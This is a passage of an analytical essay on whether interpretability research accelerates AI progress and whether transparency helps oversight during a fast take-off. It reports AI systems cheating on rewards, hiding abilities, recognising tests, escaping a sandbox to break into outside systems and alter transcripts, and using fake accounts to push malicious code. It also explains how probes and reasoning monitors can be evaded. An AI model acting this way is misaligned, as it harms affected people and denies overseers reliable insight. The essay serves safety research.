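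The volume of code still provides some evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new lines were as good and as concise as the old ones and put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one because many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code until late 2025. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's size and wording and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them.

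METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR therefore mostly measured people doing research faster, and AI was not yet doing all the research itself.

### Choosing experiments

Transparency could speed up research most by helping researchers learn more from each experiment, because computing power for experiments is scarce. But AI models are getting better at deciding what to try next anyway, as Anthropic found in a test based on real work. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, then asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude that knew how the session ended judged the answers. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51 per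 cent of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat it 64 per cent of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers went wrong at one decision in four, Mythos Preview would have the better idea at roughly 31 per cent of all decisions, which would make it useful for a second opinion but not yet a replacement for the researcher.

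In another Anthropic project, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they narrowed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment.

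However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Transparency could still help here, because a real understanding of networks might let researchers predict which ideas will work at larger scale, and having more agents run small experiments won't obviously solve that problem. For most other decisions about experiments, models' judgement seems to be improving through ordinary training and practice, which reduces what transparency could add.

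### What interpretability teams work on

The companies' own interpretability teams have meanwhile moved away from the work most likely to produce strong transparency. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and now worked on practical problems in AI safety. They thought near-complete reverse-engineering was still far out of reach, though they could not rule out that it would work with more time and investment.

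The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately the tools reconstructed a model's activity at a given sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a better score made possible. The team learned more when it tried to put the tools to practical use. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built from a few of an autoencoder's features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The team now ties its research to proxy tasks, which have a measurable result and stand in for the real goal.

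Their example of good practice comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests had fallen to zero because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction in its internal activity that corresponded to this recognition and subtracted it, and the model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering did better here than more complex methods. Steering is the same kind of intervention as Astra's edit to Qwen, and it requires equally little knowledge of how the model works.

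Anthropic's team has made a similar move. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

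One of the team's recent tools, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, gives an idea of what this involves. The tool builds on an earlier one, the Jacobian lens, which reads out concepts from a model's middle layers in three steps:

1. At one position in a text, calculate how a slight change in the activity at a middle layer would change the model's later activity. The result is a table of numbers called a Jacobian.
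2. Repeat this at a large number of positions and average the tables.
3. Apply the average to new activity at that layer, to read off the words it points towards.

Some positions produce very noisy tables, which distort the average. The new version sorts the activity into clusters, calculates a table for each cluster and learns how much weight to give each table. In practice, this mostly means discarding the bad clusters. The new version is better at revealing the intermediate ideas in a model's reasoning. Like an activation verbalizer, it could help show that a model is planning to cheat, but not what algorithm produces the plan.

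Two leading companies moved their specialists away from ambitious interpretability, which is some evidence that it hadn't been producing large capability gains. The evidence isn't strong, because a company could give a promising training idea to another team and say nothing. Lindsey's list also includes one subject, generalisation, that capability developers care about as much as safety researchers do. A good theory of generalisation, which Pachocki says OpenAI lacks, would help people predict misbehaviour and let them identify which training data are worth paying for.

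The shift to practical work may also make these two teams less likely to reach a sudden, major insight into how networks learn. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post objected that researchers who choose projects for their foreseeable benefits are unlikely to make the most important breakthroughs, since Newton could hardly have predicted what mechanics would lead to.

Goodfire still has the larger ambition. The Information reported that Goodfire and OpenAI had held talks about an acquisition or a partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work. A company like OpenAI could use Goodfire's methods to monitor, debug or align its models. Debugging is the most likely of these to improve capability, because much the same tools would help an engineer find out why a model learned to cheat in training and why it failed to learn algebra.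 Altman's interest suggests that OpenAI expects the research to be useful, but it is not evidence that such research has contributed to the acceleration so far.

### What secrecy hides

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". An interpretability finding that made training cheaper would fit that description. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. As a result, METR wrote, readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

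The public explanations' failure to mention interpretability is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't contributed to the speed-up. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it has contributed noticeably, and an 80 per cent chance that Anthropic would keep such a contribution secret. Finding no public sign of a contribution then lowers the 10 per cent only to about 8 per cent.

METR's estimate of AI's share is more informative, because METR's staff had seen the redacted evidence when they made it. If AI help explains 80 per cent of the acceleration, human interpretability research, hiring and everything else together explain the other 20 per cent. Human interpretability research therefore can't be the main cause unless METR is badly wrong. But if AI agents made a finding by studying a network's internals, it would presumably count as AI help. The 80 per cent could include a modest contribution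 from such findings without anyone outside Anthropic knowing.

Secrecy also delays information about the pace itself. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely to be too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

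Anthropic's safety policy has a related threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

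Outsiders know even less about how companies use their computing power. *When AI builds itself* gives no breakdown between training, experiments and running Claude for Anthropic's own staff. That breakdown would help outsiders estimate how soon a shortage of computing power for experiments will slow research, and therefore how useful a better understanding of networks would be. METR's assessment also covers only one company. OpenAI has reported a record number of experiments per researcher, but METR has published no comparable study of the cause.

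### A trigger or an extra push

Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace without anything close to strong transparency. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such extrapolations are fragile because they assume that the 45 per cent of the work in the example above will also speed up. But they show that a fast take-off could begin without interpretability, which is a strong reason to doubt that transparency would be the decisive trigger.

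The acceleration also means a one-off gain saves less time. A discovery that would have saved a year of work at the old pace saves only six months when research moves twice as fast.

The fourth of the five claims, however, now looks more likely: that transparency's gains would arrive when AI is doing much of AI research. Strong transparency still seems some way off, and AI's share of the research is growing quickly, so an insight that depends on strong transparency would probably come after AI has taken over much more of the work. The findings about attention sinks and short convolutions took two to four years to shape large models, but today an agent could implement such an idea within hours of reading about it and test it on small models overnight.

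Testing a new idea at full scale would still take a large training run, which many other ideas would also need. Anthropic says that its staff, working with Claude, already come up with far more ideas than they can pursue. An ordinary interpretability finding would add to that backlog. A finding that showed researchers which other ideas to drop would be much more valuable, and increasingly so as AI adds to the backlog.

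## Whether transparency would make a fast take-off easier to manage

The last of the five claims is that better oversight would not make up for the time transparency takes away. Losing time is harmful because people have safety work to finish before AI becomes dangerous. If transparency shortens that work by more than it shortens the take-off, or gives people a reason to slow down, the faster take-off could be easier to manage.

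### A race between two kinds of progress

In April 2025, Amodei described interpretability as being in a race with model intelligence. He expected a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, but thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, AI that capable would arrive three to nine years before the tool for inspecting it. Anthropic had a more ambitious goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

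Amodei thought even partial progress in interpretability would help, because each advance lets people diagnose more problems. He wanted more researchers in the field and laws requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, which might give the United States and other democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use part of that lead to let interpretability catch up with AI capabilities. He opposed requiring scans at that stage because nobody knew what a law should require.

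If interpretability research also makes models more capable, it will bring very powerful AI closer, making it harder to develop a reliable way to inspect models before that AI arrives. Whether the research is still worth pursuing depends on what people could do with a model whose workings they understood.

### What people could do with a readable model

Developers' safety tests mostly record how a model behaves, so they are weak at catching a deceptive model, which will behave well whenever it expects a test. Amodei compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. With a good enough scan of a model's internals, a developer could look directly for a tendency to lie or seek power, retrain the model and scan it again to check the result. In an early trial at Anthropic, a red team gave a model a hidden fault, and several blue teams tried to work out what was wrong. More than one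 succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

After a model misbehaves, its developers need to know why. A model that broke into a real computer because it thought it was in a simulation needs a different remedy from one that knew the computer was real. A wrong guess about the cause can waste a training run. Developers would have time for few wrong guesses in a fast take-off, so it becomes more valuable to find causes quickly as progress speeds up.

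Transparency could also produce evidence that convinces people who aren't already worried. Amodei wrote that nobody had caught a model "red-handed" thinking power-hungry thoughts in a realistic setting, so the debate rested on theoretical arguments that some people find compelling and others laughable. Good evidence is even more important for an agreement between rivals, because two companies or countries that promise to stop when their models become dangerous need a test of danger that both trust. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on existing benchmarks.

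Forecasting is the use most directly related to the speed of take-off. A government that finishes examining one model after its successor has come out would gain a lot from knowing in advance what the successor can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a way to forecast rare misbehaviour from small sets of tests, but it predicts how an existing model will behave after release, not what the next one will be able to do. McGrath's feature scores come closer because they show in advance what a model would learn from a text, though predicting that a model will learn pirate talk from pirate texts is much simpler than predicting the abilities of a new frontier model.

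Justifying a pause requires much less understanding of a model than clearing it for release. One well-documented case of a model planning to deceive its developers might be enough to justify a pause. Clearing a model for release means ruling out such plans, which probably takes something close to strong transparency. So for some time, interpretability may be more useful for justifying a pause than for showing that it is safe to continue.

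### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

How much transparency adds also depends on how well people can oversee models without it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A model's written reasoning has been one of the best sources of such evidence. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues recommended monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warned that some misbehaviour would get through and that developers' own design decisions could make the reasoning less informative.

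That now seems to be happening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make written reasoning a poorer guide: solving problems without writing the reasoning down, and controlling what the reasoning says. Models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, were better at the first, and some changes in architecture also improved it. Training by reward and training on text written by other models could increase the second. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they get more intelligent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6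 Sol.

Transparency becomes more valuable when a model stops writing down its reasoning, because its internal activity can still be read. But if an interpretability finding makes training more efficient, the next models will predict text better, and so will probably reason more without writing. This would weaken the easiest kind of oversight, which is reading a model's written reasoning. Better reading of internals would have to make up for that loss before it improved oversight overall.

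Developers may be able to slow the decline in other ways. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its output:

information in the reasoning = uncertainty about the output before reading it − uncertainty after reading it

The reward doesn't come from a monitor, so the model isn't learning to satisfy one. The method improved monitoring in all three models the researchers tried it on. Those models' reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide things from a monitor. If this works on frontier models, written reasoning will stay useful for longer, and there will be less need for transparency to make up for its loss.

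### What audits have found

Anthropic used model internals when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two copies of the model that learn together. The first is an activation verbalizer, which describes the internal activity at one point. The second sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity:

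activity → description → reconstructed activity

A better reconstruction brings a higher reward, so the first copy learns to put as much information as it can into the description. In the audit, the descriptions showed that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers also had AI agents investigate a model that someone had deliberately trained to have bad aims. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they couldn't see the model's training data.

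The weakness is that the training doesn't directly reward a description for being true. It may barely penalize a false detail if the rest of the description carries enough information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings by independent methods, which takes time that a company in a fast take-off might not have.

Most other tests also use planted faults. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, and in March it released 56 models with hidden behaviours for auditors to practise on. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by accident in ordinary training. Deliberate underperformance has been harder to catch. In one exercise, neither outputs nor simple readings of internals reliably distinguished a model that was holding back from one that was just weak, though further training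 did bring out the hidden ability. A model that hides what it can do would make a take-off look slower than it is.

Probes have produced the clearest practical result. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for instance by copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem itself. Three of the strongest open models cheated in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Goodfire used simple invented examples of code to find a direction in the models' internal activity that accompanied cheating, and built probes to detect it. The probes caught cases that a language model reading the models' written reasoning had missed.

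Probes also take less effort than searching transcripts afterwards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. This wider search found no further incidents of similar severity. A probe can run while the model works, so a developer could stop a model that is cheating before it finishes.

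Transparency tools help only if people use them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later said that its monitor for written reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, searched the outside investigators' 91-page report and found no mention of interpretability. The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had altered parts of roughly 7 per cent of those the investigators evaluated. The investigators couldn't question the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Better interpretability tools would not have fixed that, although Henry also thinks the existing ones are too immature for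 such long and complex episodes.

A test at AISI shows why it would be useful to read a model's internals. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but gave it real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Either training has improved, or the newer models are better at recognising tests. Only the first would be reassuring, but good behaviour in a test is equally consistent with both.

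### METR's verdict on the risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". Its previous rating was "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company argued in part that its alignment assessments made severe hidden misalignment unlikely. METR's staff examined this argument in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think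 its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a closer look might change some of these judgements.

A take-off would remove the main protection METR identified, which is limited AI capability. Transparency and other safeguards would then have to provide protection that they don't yet provide. If interpretability soon led to a large capability gain, that gain would probably arrive before the audits were good enough to compensate for it.

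### Training a model on what the tools show

Companies might also damage the tools by using them in training. Suppose a developer has a probe for deception and subtracts its reading from the model's reward:

reward = score on the task − penalty × probe reading

A model trained against a deception probe can raise its reward by deceiving less, or by deceiving just as much with internal activity that the probe doesn't detect. Training favours whichever change is easier, and if that is the second, the model looks honest but is as deceptive as before. Some safety researchers call training against a probe "the most forbidden technique" because it weakens people's ability to see what the model is doing.

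Hobbhahn and Chan worry about a related problem, which they call leaking the test set. If researchers publish good tools for detecting deception, companies may train their models until the tools find nothing. That would remove the kinds of deception researchers had thought of, but the models might still deceive in many other ways. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest keeping some tests in reserve.

Goodfire replies that much depends on how a developer connects the tool to training. In its hallucination work, it ran the reward probe on a frozen copy of the model. McGrath reports that this kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. That is good evidence against the simplest kind of evasion. But researchers can check for hallucinations by looking up the facts, and they have no comparable way to check for hidden motives, so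 they might never find out if a model learned to evade a probe for deception.

Critics have a stronger objection to Goodfire's other method, which lets developers choose the features a model learns from each text. They argue that this is safe only if developers can identify and correctly interpret all the features, because whatever they block can reappear in parts of the model they don't understand. Those parts are large, since sparse autoencoders miss much of what a model computes. A more sympathetic researcher points to human compassion. A person can feel distress just from believing that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain must somehow connect its rewards to its own beliefs, and compassion doesn't wear off with age. This suggests that a safe design is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has found one.

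Experiments with lie detectors support both sides. Training against a detector made models more honest when the detector caught most lies, when the models learned from examples they hadn't just produced, and when a penalty kept them close to their original behaviour. Under other conditions, the models could learn to evade the detector.

McGrath's second answer is to use one set of tools for training and another for testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run constantly, while a developer tests a model thoroughly only once before release and can use slower methods that need more compute. If each set misses 10 per cent of problems and their failures are unrelated, both miss 1 per cent, but the second set adds nothing if it fails in the same cases as the first. McGrath acknowledges that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, which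 limits how different they can be. He also calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them on a frontier model.

In a fast take-off, the danger is that a company makes its models more capable by training them in a way that breaks the interpretability tools it uses to oversee them. Nanda still wants researchers to practise training with these tools. He expects this to improve both capability and alignment, and thinks the only way to learn whether it breaks the tools is to try. That seems right for small models, where a failure would do little harm. With a frontier model in the middle of a take-off, the company might not discover the failure until it already relied on the tools.

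### Open, graded or closed research

If some findings do make models more capable, it matters who learns of them. Hobbhahn and Chan see good reasons to publish: alignment is probably hard enough to need many people building on one another's work, and publication brings in newcomers and exposes mistakes. But nobody can take back a published insight. They therefore propose graded release, in which researchers first show risky work to a few people they trust and publish safer work widely. Intermediate options include safety forums and preprints, and academic conferences reach the widest audience. They consider fundamental insights about networks the riskiest, tools such as probes less risky, and reports of additional circuits barely risky.

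In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares goes further in wanting a network of researchers from different organisations who share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. In 2023 he thought it was too early to make the field private, because secrecy would slow its growth, but that it would have to become private before it succeeded. Bushnaq wanted people to set up the necessary rules, vetting and confidentiality agreements early, because doing it late would take up time when time matters most.

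Nanda strongly opposes secrecy. He thinks interpretability is crucial and that researchers aren't yet very good at it, so the field needs to be large and open. He says that if publishing a project would do harm, the researcher should usually have chosen a different one. That is sensible advice when the danger is obvious from the start, but Bushnaq argued that people may not recognise a dangerous insight until years later.

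Secrecy does more harm if interpretability advances through tools. The commenter on Soares's post who imagined a standard software package argued that technology improves through use, as thousands of people report faults and make small improvements. A closed group can keep a single big insight to itself without losing much, but it can't easily replace those users. Another commenter pointed out that if the researchers who worry most about safety stop sharing their work, people who worry less will build the leading systems.

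A closed network may not work across companies. Cotra writes that competitors find it socially and legally very hard to share detailed information in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from what they publish. Public evidence also lets outside scientists take part and judge whether evaluators have done a good job. She is talking about evidence of risk, which isn't easy to publish without also revealing insights that improve training. Anthropic, for example, removed most of the key evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research pace because that evidence could have helped other developers.

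### Public gains and private gains

Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous level of AI in 24 months and its nearest rival in 27. An interpretability finding then saves six months for anyone who knows about it.

| What happens to the finding | Leader gets there | Rival gets there | Leader's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes it | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months |
| Someone publishes it | Month 18 | Month 21 | 3 months |
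| The leader keeps it secret | Month 18 | Month 27 | 9 months |
| The leader keeps it secret and pauses for six months | Month 24 | Month 27 | 3 months |

If the finding is published, everyone has six months less, and the leader still can't pause for more than three months without falling behind. Keeping the finding secret gives the leader room for a longer pause. If it uses that room well, as in the last row, no time is lost, and it gets six months to study a model close to the dangerous level, when safety research is likely to be most informative.

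But the leader would have to choose to pause, giving up revenue and power. Its motives can also be mixed. Amodei's essay says that Anthropic will use interpretability to gain a unique commercial advantage, and that competitors who don't want this should invest in the field too. In the discussion of Hobbhahn and Chan's post, one commenter suspected that Anthropic's interpretability team was under substantial pressure to produce work useful for capabilities. Others thought that the team mostly chose its own research. Even if they were right, the company would still decide how to use the results.

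Graded release also depends on the finding staying secret. Researchers reached the idea behind short convolutions by at least three separate routes. If a rival rediscovers a finding after two months, the result is close to the second row of the table instead of the third, because the rival has the capability gain but not necessarily the safety tools that came with it. I expect graded release to work best for the rare finding that clearly improves training and does little for oversight. For tools such as probes, the benefit of having every company use them seems to easily outweigh the small risk of acceleration.

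### A break-even example

Whether a gain is worth its cost comes down to simple arithmetic:

margin = time until dangerous AI − time the remaining safety work needs

change in the margin = safety work saved + delay bought − time lost

If transparency makes a fast take-off arrive six months sooner, as the defender of open tools supposed, it improves the margin only if the time it saves on safety work and the delay it makes possible add up to more than six months.

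Suppose that dangerous AI is 36 months away and the safety work will take 48 months, so the work will finish 12 months late. If transparency brings the AI forward by six months, it has to shorten the safety work by more than six months, or 12.5 per cent, to reduce that delay. Shortening the work by 10 per cent would save 4.8 months and leave it 13.2 months late, while shortening it by 25 per cent would save 12 months and leave it six months late.

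That percentage depends on how much safety work there is. If the work needed only 12 months, transparency would have to halve it to save six months. So people who think alignment is very hard have more reason to accept some acceleration in return for better tools, unless they also think the tools would help little with the hardest parts.

A chance of a long delay can change the result. If transparency saves 4.8 months, as in the earlier case, and also has a 10 per cent chance of producing evidence strong enough to bring about a two-year international pause, the pause adds 2.4 months on average. The total benefit is then 7.2 months, which is more than the time lost to faster AI progress. The average also understates the value of the pause here, because people are certain to be late without transparency, while with it they have a 10 per cent chance of finishing with almost 11 months to spare.

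If a take-off would otherwise last 12 months, making research 10 per cent faster throughout would shorten it by about 1.1 months, and doubling the speed of research would shorten it by six. It seems that a good auditing tool could easily save 1.1 months of safety work. To save six months, transparency would have to transform safety research, perhaps by letting people trust the work of AI agents that do most of it.

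### What a six-week delay buys

Regaining time is much harder than losing it. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the details in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January because it wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

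In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason the effect is small is that the delay doesn't apply to all of Anthropic's research, as *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes. Anthropic's staff and their AI agents can keep improving methods in the meantime, and other companies can continue as before.

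Two to three days out of 42 is about 5 to 7 per cent. At that rate, offsetting a six-month acceleration would take 60 to 90 delays of 42 days each, or seven to ten years of postponed training. This extrapolation isn't meant literally, because a pause that covered all research at every leading company would gain far more time per week. But it suggests that a single company can't undo a large capability gain by briefly delaying its next training run.

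Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Transparency can lead to a long delay only if it produces evidence strong enough to change minds on questions like this in more than one country.

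So far, visible misbehaviour has done more to build support for slowing down than anything researchers have found inside a model. Cotra attributes the recent support to the incidents of 2026 and the apparent acceleration of AI progress, both of which people could see without interpretability. Anthropic, however, said that no incident had prompted its own delay. Until evidence from inside models starts to persuade governments, if transparency sped up AI by six months, shorter safety work would have to make up for almost all of the lost time.
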